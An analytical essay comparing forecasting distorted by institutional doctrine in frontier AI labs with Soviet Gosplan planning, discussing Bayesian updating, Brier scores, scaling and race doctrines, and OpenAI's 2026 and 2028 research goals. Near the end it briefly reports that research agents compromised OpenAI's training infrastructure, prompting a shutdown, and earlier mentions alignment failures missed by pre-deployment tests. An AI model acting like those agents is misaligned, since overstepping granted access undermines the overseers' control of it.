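# How Institutional Doctrine Distorts Forecasting Inside Frontier AI Companies

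## Doctrine, forecasts and the Soviet comparison

Frontier AI companies, or frontier labs, train artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the best known. People in these firms constantly forecast how good the next model will be, when AI will do a researcher's job, how much customers will pay for a model and how likely it is to cause serious harm. Many of them also hold strong general convictions about AI, and their employers have based strategy and spending on those convictions. Institutional doctrine distorts forecasting when people rely on these convictions for a forecast they should have based on evidence.

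The Soviet Union had an older version of this problem. Its leaders treated a theory of history and economics as settled, employed economists and statisticians to predict the economy, and also ran it. Historians can trace how the leaders' convictions affected the figures produced by officials below them. This doesn't prove that AI companies behave the same way, but it gives researchers specific things to look for in the labs.

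### Forecasts, targets and doctrines

A forecast is a claim about what is likely to happen, which events can show to be wrong, while a target is what an organization intends to achieve. OpenAI's plan to have automated AI researchers by March 2028 is a target. An employee who put the chance of meeting that date at 40% would be making a forecast. The two look alike on a slide, but a missed target is a reason to work harder, whereas a missed forecast is a reason to reconsider the assumptions behind it. Soviet planners argued over this difference in 1927.

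A doctrine is a conviction that an organization treats as settled and uses to judge people, questions and evidence. Suppose everybody at a lab believes that bigger models will be better, and a junior researcher gets a result that suggests otherwise. Their shared belief is a doctrine if colleagues conclude that the researcher lacks good judgement, rather than checking the result and lowering their estimates.

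A forecast is distorted when it follows doctrine instead of evidence. The useful test is whether the forecast would have changed if the evidence had been different. Whether the forecast proves correct doesn't settle the question, because honest forecasters are often wrong and a doctrine can be true.

### What Bayes' rule allows a believer

Strong belief is not itself a bias. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, lets a person start from high confidence and fixes only how far each new observation should shift it:

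odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the belief is true ÷ its probability if the rival view is true)

An analyst who is 90% sure of a doctrine gives it odds of 9 to 1. If a test result is twice as likely under the rival view, the odds fall to 9 to 2 and the analyst's confidence falls to 82%. One such result is not enough reason to give up the doctrine, but repeated results like it would lower confidence much further.

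| Contrary observations | Odds | Confidence in the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 to 2 | 82% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 9 to 16 | 36% |
| 5 | 9 to 32 | 22% |

A second analyst sees the same five results but stays at 90%, explaining each one away by saying that the test was badly designed, the training run had a bug or the model was old. In the formula, explaining a result away means setting the ratio to 1, which treats the result as equally likely under both views. Sometimes that is correct. The five results may also share one cause, in which case they count for little more than one. Each excuse may look reasonable at the time, and no single one shows that the analyst is protecting a belief.

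The distortion appears when analysts count good news as evidence but explain away bad news. Suppose that in any quarter a worrying result has a 20% chance of appearing if the doctrine is true and a 40% chance if the rival view is true. A quarter without one is then mild evidence for the doctrine, and should raise an analyst's confidence in it from 90% to 92%. After five quiet quarters and five worrying ones, an analyst who started at 90% and counted every quarter would be at 54%, while one who started at the same point but counted only the quiet quarters would be at 97%. Analysts can guard against this by writing down, before a result arrives, how likely it is under each view.

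### Scoring forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 90% likely, about nine in ten of them happen. Calibration doesn't measure the quality of a single forecast, and a forecaster who always quotes the average rate can be calibrated without being very useful.

The Brier score also rewards informative forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. If the event happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.36. A bold forecast therefore improves the expected score only when the confidence is justified. For events that happen 60% of the time, always saying 90% gives an average score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from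 always saying 50%. Saying 60% gives 0.24. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so they gain nothing by trying to sound loyal or bold.

Both tools need many forecasts with clear outcomes. A conviction about the whole future of AI is close to a single forecast, and it may take years to resolve. Forecasters therefore look for smaller quantities that the conviction implies. One is an AI model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for two hours, or that an employer could rely on it for a two-hour job.

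### Three doctrines in the labs' own documents

The scaling doctrine is the conviction that more computing power, data and training will keep producing more capable AI without a new kind of method. It began as an observation. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* says that some of the company's people noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, when the computation going into the largest models was growing tenfold a year. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic made the idea precise with scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's size and training to its performance. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly writes that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after consistent returns across several projects. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned for and oriented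 its research around a few very scalable directions.

That was a sensible response to evidence, but it also changed what evidence the company would collect afterwards, since a lab that runs mostly scalable experiments learns little about the alternatives. It is also unclear what the doctrine rules out. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, could then be seen as another product of scale, though a stricter reading could treat them as the new kind of method that the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary. If every new method counts as scaling, no result could be evidence against the doctrine. Pachocki does give a reason for the broad reading, which is that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power, and an outsider with the data could check this.

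Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has stated the belief less firmly. In a podcast remark that Willison (2024) reposted from a Bloomberg report, Amodei called "scaling laws" a misnomer for "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. His statement leaves the belief open to evidence, but a company may still spend and hire as though it were certain.

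Safety by default is the conviction that AI built with current methods, and corrected as problems appear, will be safe enough unless shown otherwise. The phrase is an analyst's label, and some labs reject the view. The nearest statement of it by a lab is in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with great caution, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems, in which each release teaches the company how to make the next one safe. OpenAI writes, "In the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier, more strongly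 worded version, in which OpenAI called its former level of caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The company later changed the word to "outsized".

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, publicly objected that the post tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His complaint is about the burden of proof, which Bayes' rule can't settle. Two executives may agree that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and still disagree about release, because one wants proof of danger and the other wants proof of safety. Either position is arguable, but the forecast goes wrong when forecasters let the burden of proof affect their estimate and conclude from "nobody has proved it dangerous" that "the risk is low".

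It would be unfair to attribute the whole doctrine to OpenAI, because the same post warns against assuming "alignment by default", alignment being the match between an AI's behavior and human intentions and values. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* committed the company to operating as if the risks were existential, and to changing its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. Pachocki is blunter: "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". He also believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, departs further from the assumption of alignment by default. It starts from the premise that the models may have flawed values, and asks them to support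 human oversight for that reason.

An episode from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to say which side an event supports. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. Defenders of learning by deployment can cite a problem found and corrected on a small scale, while critics can cite tests that gave no warning. The episode is weak evidence for either side unless the two would have made different predictions beforehand.

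The race doctrine is the belief that a lab must stay at the frontier because less careful rivals would otherwise lead. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground. The commercial version is in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. By the same account, Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Pachocki likewise writes that OpenAI focuses on self-improving AI because this is the only way to remain at the frontier. But he also writes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, will hold back further scaling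 on its own as needed, and he finds the idea of racing at all costs absurd.

The race doctrine includes the forecasts that powerful AI will arrive whatever a given lab does and that the lab's rivals would be less careful. Each should be assigned a probability, like any other forecast. Each frontier lab's work is part of the evidence that persuades the others of the first forecast. Each of three labs could look at the other two, correctly conclude that the race would continue without it, and keep racing. Although none of them would have reasoned badly, the fact that all three kept racing would be weak evidence that the race was unavoidable.

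### What the labs forecast

The most technical forecasts concern training. A large training run is expensive, so a lab wants to know what it will get before paying. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), an investor's account of a talk by Anthropic's Ted Moskovitz, describes a team called Science of Scaling that works to reduce this uncertainty before the company commits the computing power. The run soon shows whether the forecast was right, and a wrong forecast costs money. Even so, Pachocki admits that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that the results become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable.

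In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It expected systems "soon" to do tasks that take a person days or weeks, and estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling 40-fold a year. The years help anyone checking the forecasts, but "very small", "significant" and "soon" are less helpful because no one defined in advance what would qualify.

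Labs also forecast when a model will reach a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets out such commitments in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reaches a threshold sooner than forecast, the safeguards may not be ready.

Forecasts of risk are the hardest to score. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning has no probability attached. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it played the danger down quite a lot, so alarming words are poor evidence of how seriously a company takes the risks.

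AI companies' public economic forecasts are vaguer than the ones implied by their spending. OpenAI concedes that the effect of AI on jobs has been hard to anticipate, and expects daily life to feel surprisingly constant. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. A company would not sign such contracts unless it expected a great deal of growth, whether or not it had put a number on that forecast.

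### Who planned and who forecast in the Soviet Union

The government created Gosplan, the state planning commission, in February 1921. Gosplan issued its first outline of a general plan in 1925, and planners drew up the First Five-Year Plan in 1927. Kushnirsky, who described Gosplan in *Soviet Planning*, spent almost 14 years at the Ukrainian branch of its research institute before emigrating in 1979. He led a team there that built statistical models of the economy.

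By the 1970s, Gosplan began each annual plan by working out rough "control figures" in the first quarter of the year and sending them down the hierarchy. Ministries and enterprises filled in the detail and argued for changes, usually for lower output targets and more resources. Gosplan then assigned the final targets. According to Kushnirsky, the apparatus of the Communist Party's Central Committee had the final say, and its departments supervised the whole process. Rindzevičiūtė (2019), in *The Unlikely Revolutionaries*, emphasizes informal bargaining between Gosplan, the ministries and the enterprises. Kushnirsky also describes this bargaining, so in both accounts the plan's figures were not simply anyone's best estimates.

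Most professional estimators worked elsewhere, in research institutes. Gosplan's chairman approved the research plan of Kushnirsky's institute each year, and institutes needed special permission to get planning data. Kushnirsky reports that Gosplan never put modelling results directly into a plan, though officials could take them into account. Submitting results was "potentially dangerous" because researchers might lose their jobs if Gosplan rejected them, though Kushnirsky adds that the research was very poor in the cases that came to mind. The list of abbreviations in *The Power of Systems* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2016) gives some idea of how many bodies existed alongside Gosplan in the late Soviet period. It includes a State Committee for Science and Technology, an Institute of World Economics and International Relations and an institute of systems research.

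Kojevnikov (2024), in a review of *The Will to Predict*, gives examples of good Soviet forecasting: Nikolai Kondratiev's theory of half-century business cycles in the 1920s, Leonid Kantorovich's mathematics of resource use, which later won him a Nobel Prize, and Nikita Moiseev's computer models of nuclear winter. Kojevnikov also raises the objection that planners shouldn't be judged by accuracy, as they usually are, because a plan gave people a motivating image of the future and so helped to shape it. A lab leader could defend an optimistic date for AGI in the same way. That defence works as long as everybody knows the date is a target, but not once someone else schedules safeguards or borrows money on the assumption that it is a forecast.

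Kushnirsky gives evidence that Soviet doctrine did not always drive the numbers. Soviet theory had a "law" that the output of machinery and materials must grow faster than the output of consumer goods. Planners could find an excuse to break it, for instance that it applied only in the long run, and the five-year plan for 1971–1975 reversed the order. The attempt failed, and heavy industry kept growing faster. Kushnirsky concludes that theory in this case only explained what had already happened. A lab's convictions might likewise justify decisions that executives made for money or rivalry, and removing the convictions would then leave the forecast just as skewed.

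### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet state could punish forecasters far more severely than an AI company can, since a company cannot imprison employees for pessimistic forecasts. The secret police arrested the economist Kondratiev in 1930, and the state executed him in 1938. *The Will to Predict* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2023) describes Soviet scientists as working under extreme politicization and unequal power. The later Soviet Union, where Kushnirsky's colleagues feared for their jobs, is a closer match to AI companies than Stalin's, but even then the state was practically the only employer and controlled the press. Soviet forecasts also affected the standing of the regime itself, whereas a lab can make a bad forecast without losing its right to exist. Autio-Sarasmo (2025), in a review of *The Will to Predict*, observes that scientific prediction relates to the legitimacy and power of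 government.

Gosplan's researchers had nothing comparable to the checks on an AI lab. A lab's employees can leave for a competitor, and former employees can criticize it in public, as Brundage did. A blogger can keep the old wording of a company's post after the company edits it. Investors get a filing in which false statements carry legal penalties, and anybody with a subscription can test a released model. Labs also publish some bad news about themselves. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a framework for reporting misaligned behavior in its models, with six initial reports, and principles for assessment by outsiders.

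However, these outside pressures work unevenly. Competition hurts a lab whose models are worse than its rivals', but does little to correct a belief they all share. Investors may reward optimism. Public tests cover released models, and Pachocki notes that current algorithms improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to quantify, so good test results may make a system look better than it is. Even Stalin's government made room for accurate work that it badly needed. Rindzevičiūtė recounts that the campaign against cybernetics as a "pseudoscience" spared computer science because weapons and aircraft depended on it. Similarly, a lab should be most honest when forecasting training results, since a wrong forecast wastes an expensive run within months. An error in its forecasts of catastrophic risk brings no such quick financial loss, so the Soviet comparison is stronger for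 those forecasts.

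## Targets that replace forecasts

Until the end of the 1920s, Soviet economists could argue in print about how to plan, including whether a plan needed a forecast. Nikolai Kondratiev, Vladimir Bazarov and Vladimir Groman, of the "genetic" school, thought it did, and wanted plans to be based on trends already under way in the economy. Stanislav Strumilin and other Communist planners belonged to the "teleological" school, which started from what the state wanted and worked back to the means.

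The two camps were closer than their labels suggest. According to *Principles and Procedures of Planning*, a history of the debate, Groman was the strictest of the geneticists and held that the direction of change was already fixed and planners could do little to alter it. Bazarov thought the state could give orders to industry but could only forecast agriculture, which depended on the weather and on many peasants selling in markets. Strumilin accepted that forecasts should dominate a one-year plan, but he gave planners more freedom over longer periods and put goals first in a plan for fifteen or twenty years.

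The camps also disagreed about what to calculate first. The geneticists wanted to begin with a forecast of what consumers would buy, while the teleologists wanted to begin with targets for steel, electricity and other basic industries, then fit in the rest of industry and leave agriculture until last. The order mattered because whatever planners calculate last has to absorb the errors in everything before it.

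### Kondratiev's critique of the 1927 draft

In March 1927 Gosplan presented a draft plan for the five years from 1926/27 to 1930/31 (Soviet economic years began in October). Gosplan's journal then printed Kondratiev's *Critical Remarks on the Plan for the Development of the National Economy* (1927). Kondratiev thought industrialization was essential for raising living standards, but he objected to how Gosplan had arrived at its numbers.

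He began with something Strumilin had already conceded, that a plan's assignments must be realistic. An assignment is realistic only if the state could achieve it in the conditions that will exist at the time. Planners can choose a goal without predicting anything, but to judge whether it is realistic, they have to forecast how the economy will probably develop, what means the state will have of influencing it, and what that influence will probably achieve.

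Strumilin had also written that the plan's assignments were "only targets, not forecasts". He compared planning to engineering, where several engineers can solve the same building problem in different ways and nobody asks which design is the correct prediction. Kondratiev replied that an engineer takes the materials and money as given, whereas someone planning a whole economy has to work out whether they will exist. Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's leaders, raised the practical problem that once brick production had reached its limit, no amount of forcing the pace would make factories "out of thin air".

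Kondratiev then pointed out that, right after insisting that the figures were not forecasts, Strumilin wrote that "in forecasting" the planners did not guarantee complete fulfillment on schedule. Strumilin thus treated the figures as targets when asked for the evidence behind them, but as forecasts when asked what would happen if the country missed them.

In the draft, industrial output was to grow by 69.3%, agricultural output by 24.1%, accumulation (the savings available for investment) by 93%, and the productivity of industrial labor by 49%. Kondratiev could find almost no reasoning for choosing these figures over others. He wrote that the published material "decrees these figures rather than substantiating them". Gosplan said it had used successive approximation, which means drafting a version and refining it repeatedly. Kondratiev thought this was no method at all, because it did not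 explain how the planners had chosen the figures in the first version.

Where the draft did give reasons, they were circular. The planners derived the growth of consumer goods partly from the size of the market, but the market depended on the growth of towns and incomes, which depended on how fast industry grew. The reasoning was even more circular for capital goods, the machines and materials that producers buy, because their market was, in Strumilin's words, "primarily industry itself". He then derived much of the plan for agriculture from the plan for industry.

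An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that industry buys 60% of its own output and sells the rest to outsiders, such as households and farms:

output = 0.6 × output + outside demand, so output = 2.5 × outside demand

Suppose industry buys 60% of its own output and outsiders, meaning households and farms, buy the rest. If outsiders can afford 40 units, industry can sell 100. But suppose a planner first sets output at 170. Industry will buy 102 units, so the planner enters the remaining 68 as outside demand, and the table balances. It would also balance at an output of 300, with 120 units assigned to outsiders. The arithmetic doesn't show whether outsiders could buy 68 units, or even 41.

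Gosplan relied heavily on such balances, and Kondratiev thought his colleagues had far too much faith in them. A balanced table shows that its figures agree with one another, but many tables would balance, and most of them would describe economies that could never exist. Kondratiev admitted that the circle lay partly in the economy itself, where everything is connected, and that nobody could justify a plan with complete rigor. But planners could break the circle by estimating outside demand first. The economist M. Barengol'ts had suggested using the fairly stable ratios between industries' inputs and their output, like the 60% in the example. The party leadership rejected the idea of working back from forecast demand.

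Kondratiev concluded that the planners had tried to maximize growth, consumption and stability at once, although each gets in the way of the others when pushed to the limit. He thought they had misjudged agriculture in particular, and he forecast that carrying out the plan would bring the country greater economic difficulties.

### The case for putting the goal first

The geneticists accused their opponents of ignoring reality. *Warnings in the Gosplan Report*, part of an essay that Gosplan's journal published in 1926, returns the accusation. Its author accepted that the state faced economic forces far stronger than itself, and argued that it therefore had to decide what mattered most and put its few resources there. On this view, a firm goal limits a plan, because choosing one task means postponing others.

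The author's second argument is that even an accurate forecast doesn't determine what anyone should do. A plan is a draft decision. Planners describe the current situation, compare it with the goal, settle on a precise task, and choose one way of doing it. They then work out the people, materials, sequence and completion date. They can also legitimately set the date first, since a fixed deadline will affect which method they choose.

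The essay is most persuasive when it argues that much Soviet forecasting was useless. Officials ordered five-year plans for housing that everyone involved knew the country could not build, and planners estimated how many nails they would need in the fifth year. Groman wanted to cut the grain estimate by 230 million poods (a pood is about 16 kilograms), roughly 5% of the harvest, when the margin of error was above 10%. The essay suggests making exploratory purchases instead, to find out how much grain peasants would sell and at what price. That is better forecasting than Groman's adjustment because it gathers new evidence.

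This case is serious, and more modest than the word "maximalism" suggests. The author expected to amend the plan along the way and thought that matching all production to all needs was still beyond Soviet planners. But Kondratiev's argument still applies, because planners can't work out a completion date without predicting how fast the work will go. The essay shows that a plan needs more than a forecast, but Kondratiev claimed only that a forecast is necessary.

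### From the drafts to the results

The plan the government adopted in the spring of 1929 had industrial output growing by about 180% over five years and agricultural output by about 55%, up from 69.3% and 24.1% in the 1927 draft. The comparison is rough because the two versions cover different years, and industry's rapid growth in between was a reason for some upward revision. But it is hard to see what evidence could have justified more than doubling both figures.

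Strumilin's own method included a safeguard against this. He wanted each long-range plan to have a minimum and a maximum variant, both redrawn every year. The maximum would rest on the most favorable assumptions, such as good harvests and foreign loans, and a result below the minimum would warn of trouble ahead. In 1929 the party adopted the maximum variant as the plan, so everybody was supposed to reach a figure that assumed the best case.

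The target for pig iron, the raw material for most steel, shows how doctrine influenced the numbers. In 1930 some critics thought the target of ten million tons was too low, and the planner N. A. Kovalevskii explained to them how Gosplan had set it. Estimates based on the metal industry's past growth had put the limit at four to six million tons of steel. Kovalevskii said that only "the iron will of the party" had pushed the higher figure through, with foresight based on "consciousness of the advantages of our system". By his account, confidence in socialism had roughly doubled the estimate. Later that year the leadership raised the pig iron target again, to 17 million tons.

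| | Output in 1928 | 1929 plan's target for 1932/33 | Output in 1932 | Target first reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig iron (million tons) | 3.3 | 10 | 6.2 | 1934 |
| Steel (million tons) | 4.3 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 1935 |
| Coal (million tons) | 35.5 | 75 | 64.4 | 1933 |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 5.0 | 22 | 13.5 | 1935 |
| Grain (million tons) | 73 | 106 | 55–60 | mid-1950s |

The industrial figures are official Soviet ones, which historians broadly accept for basic goods. Historians have since lowered the official figure for the 1932 grain harvest, almost 70 million tons, to the range shown. The 1932 column is a little unfair to the planners because the government declared the plan complete nine months early.

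Neither camp was entirely right. Kondratiev had called the 1927 figures "exceedingly bold and risky", yet pig iron and coal output rose by more than 80% in four years and electricity output more than doubled. The people who extrapolated from the metal industry's past did better on steel, where 1932 output was within their range despite an enormous effort to exceed it. The disaster was in agriculture, where the state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain, and millions starved in the famine of 1932–33. Kondratiev had said that the planners misjudged agriculture, but his 1927 article did not foresee a catastrophe on that scale.

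Bazarov came closest on timing. In February 1929, before the government adopted the five-year plan, he warned that starting so many gigantic projects at once, without trained staff or a settled way of organizing them, would guarantee chaos. He thought the plan would take seven years, if not ten, and steel and electricity reached their targets in the seventh year. He also thought the waste might discredit industrialization itself.

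By then the critics could not say so in public. The police arrested Groman and Bazarov in 1930, the same year as Kondratiev. In 1931 a show trial convicted Groman, along with A. M. Ginzburg, who had led a rival team drafting a five-year plan for the state body that ran industry. Bazarov spent years in prison and exile. *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, a collection that reprints much of the debate, describes how the authorities tracked down the critics as "pessimists and saboteurs". By calling forecasters saboteurs, the authorities treated a low forecast as an attack on the target.

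### OpenAI's two dates

Anthropic presents its date for "powerful AI" as a forecast, but OpenAI's best-known dates began as goals. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Pachocki described an "internal goal" timeline with two dates (OpenAI, 2025). By September 2026, the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" that would use a great deal of computing power to speed up its researchers. By March 2028, it wanted "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" that could carry out larger research projects on its own. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both dates "plausible" and admitted that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

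Pachocki and Altman hedged in different ways, and Kondratiev noticed the same difference in Strumilin. Pachocki said that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates, which treats them as a forecast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported a post on X in which Altman wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", which treats them as targets. Each statement is honest, but together they leave it unclear whether OpenAI was telling the public what it wanted or what it expected.

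Outsiders mostly heard the target as an expectation, and the warnings about failure were easy to lose in the retelling. The Information, a technology news outlet, wrote of Pachocki's "very specific prediction". By the spring, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* called it a promise and added that the intern would make small scientific discoveries. In the livestream, Altman had mentioned small discoveries separately, as something models in general might begin to make in 2026.

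The nearer date always deserved more confidence than the later one. Altman explained while taking questions that OpenAI already had many of the pieces for its next step and could predict fairly well what they would do together. This is close to the position of Strumilin's engineer, who has the bricks on site and only needs to arrange them. It supports a goal 11 months away much better than one 29 months away, which may depend on pieces that nobody has made yet. Strumilin would have expected the nearer date to rest more on prediction and the later one more on intention.

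### Whether OpenAI built its intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported the announcement and also noted that OpenAI had used its own metrics. No outside group appears to have tested the claim.

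OpenAI set no test for the goal when it announced it. In March 2026, according to the news site Hvylya's summary of the interview, Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* that an intern would be a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". The September definition keeps that length and adds that the tasks are well defined and directed by a human. This fairly describes what a human intern does, but the company settled the wording in the same post in which it announced success, so a skeptic can't tell whether the goal was easy to meet.

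Most of the evidence in the post is about how much OpenAI uses AI. By mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were running for 3.1 workdays in OpenAI's research organization for every workday of human labor. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were running more experiments each, though OpenAI points out they also had much more computing power. One team had stopped holding regular sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments, because agents were good at troubleshooting them.

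Heavy use is some evidence that an assistant is useful, since researchers have little reason to keep consulting one that wastes their time. It is weaker evidence that the assistant can do several days' work. To assess that, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The analysis also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the harder ones.

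Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the deadline that GPT-5.6, then the company's newest announced model, was preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. Brown works for the company, but as a researcher who uses both kinds of help, he is also well placed to compare them. OpenAI probably met a reasonable version of its goal, and its optimism about the near term was probably justified.

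However, a forecaster can learn less from this than from an ordinary success, because no one outside the company can say what probability "plausible" meant. If it meant 50%, OpenAI's Brier score for the intern is 0.25, the same as for a coin toss, but if it meant 80%, the score is an excellent 0.04.

The 2028 goal has already changed slightly. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted a "fully automated" researcher that could deliver projects autonomously. In September 2026 it described an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision". The new wording makes success easier to declare, though keeping people in charge is a good reason for it, and a system might well be able to work alone and still have a supervisor. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reported that the whole project was on schedule. Meeting an early goal should raise confidence in a later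 one, but confidence would rise more if OpenAI published the test for 2028 now, and more still if somebody else ran it.

### When people start to rely on the goal

A simple test of whether an organization is using a goal as a forecast is to ask what would happen if it learned that the date will slip by two years. If researchers would only work harder, the date is a target, but if the company would also be left with too much debt, too few staff or safeguards in the wrong place, somebody has been treating it as a forecast.

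The public evidence is clearest on spending. In the same livestream, OpenAI said it had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data-center capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. Altman said the company was comfortable with this given the revenue growth it thought it could see. He said that if Pachocki's work came to fruition, "which we think it will", OpenAI would need much more. Altman was treating the goal as an expectation and using it to explain how much to build. He hoped eventually to add a gigawatt a week at around $20 billion per gigawatt, or about $1 trillion a year, but said OpenAI was not yet committing to that.

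This plan is also circular. The research goals need computing power, the computing power needs revenue and investors, and the revenue depends on the research going well. Altman even suggested that robots might have to help build the data centers, so that AI would supply part of what AI needs. Such a circle can accurately describe how things work, as Kondratiev conceded about the Soviet economy. It becomes a problem when a company uses the research goal to justify its spending and the computing power it has ordered to justify the research goal. The solution, also from Kondratiev, is to estimate separately what outsiders would pay for OpenAI's products if the automated researcher came two years late.

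OpenAI is much better placed to do that than Gosplan was, because it has paying customers, and lenders can turn it down. AI Productivity reported that the company later cut its planned spending on computing to about $600 billion through 2030. That figure is hard to compare with the $1.4 trillion, since the two totals may cover different periods. But if the report is right, OpenAI cut its planned spending without giving up its research dates, which would suggest that the spending did not simply follow from the goal.

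The evidence on hiring is thinner. The Information's reporter met young AI researchers lining up at OpenAI's conference booth and thought human internships there would probably be scarce. If they are, the company may be responding to what its models can already do, which is sensible. But if it stopped training junior people now because it expected not to need senior ones later, it would be relying on the 2028 date. If that expectation proved wrong, a lab would need years to train the senior people it lacked.

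An optimistic target date is a risky basis for borrowing, because the borrower loses if progress is slow. It is a fairly cautious basis for safety planning, because a company that prepares safeguards early loses little if progress is slow and is ready if it is fast. One date can't serve both purposes well, so the people responsible for spending and for safety each need to see the range of dates behind it.

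OpenAI's safety plans may not have used the date at all. In the 2025 livestream, the company gave dates for the two research goals but for none of the five areas of safety work that Pachocki described, and he said that the problem of giving AI the right values was "definitely not solved yet". OpenAI adopted its safeguards for the research agents partly in response to events. On July 20, 2026, about seven weeks before it declared its intern goal met, the company shut down the service it used for training because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions. A company that expected capable research agents by September had a reason to tighten those restrictions before July, even if it could not have foreseen that particular failure.

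OpenAI also expects automated research to help solve alignment, so part of its safety plan depends on reaching the 2028 goal. A delay caused by slow AI progress overall would do little harm, because dangerous systems would be delayed too. It would be worse if AI became good at improving AI before it became good at alignment research. A single date for "an automated AI researcher" obscures that risk because it covers both abilities.

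### Targets that bring themselves about

When a company's forecast is also its goal, the company moves people and money towards it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. OpenAI appears to have done this on a large scale. Hvylya described the automated researcher as the company's "North Star", bringing together its work on reasoning, agents and the inner workings of models. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but doesn't make this a priority because he considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent.

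This is the best defense of ambitious targets, and it is compatible with good forecasting. Suppose OpenAI's researchers put the chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 at 30% if the company carries on as before, and at 50% if it reorganizes around the goal. Announcing the goal and reorganizing may then be an excellent decision, and the right forecast afterwards is 50%. Kondratiev allowed for this in 1927, when he included the probable results of the state's own efforts in what planners must predict. Effort can raise the odds, but an organization is wrong to infer that enough effort will make success certain.

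Putting more effort into a target also takes effort away from other work. Soviet steel output reached its target two years late, and the countryside suffered for it. At OpenAI, the effect so far seems to be slower progress in fields such as mathematics than the company thinks it could achieve. That harm is far milder and perhaps worthwhile, but it does affect forecasts. If a lab puts most of its effort into one ability, fast progress there is a poor guide to how quickly AI is improving at everything else.

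Rivals may also help a target come true through the race doctrine. If other labs read OpenAI's dates and speed up to keep pace, the published dates become more accurate for the whole industry, even though nobody has learned anything about how hard the problem is.

Believing that targets are self-fulfilling also makes it tempting to silence people who doubt them. If confidence helps produce steel, then pessimists reduce steel output, and Groman can be called a saboteur for his calculations. A lab manager could reason similarly, though less harshly, and mistake a colleague's low estimate for a lack of commitment. But people, including researchers, often work hard on projects they expect to fail. A lab can give its staff a target date and still give the 50% estimate to whoever signs the data-center contracts and schedules the safeguards.

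## Company forecasts of AI progress and how they have scored

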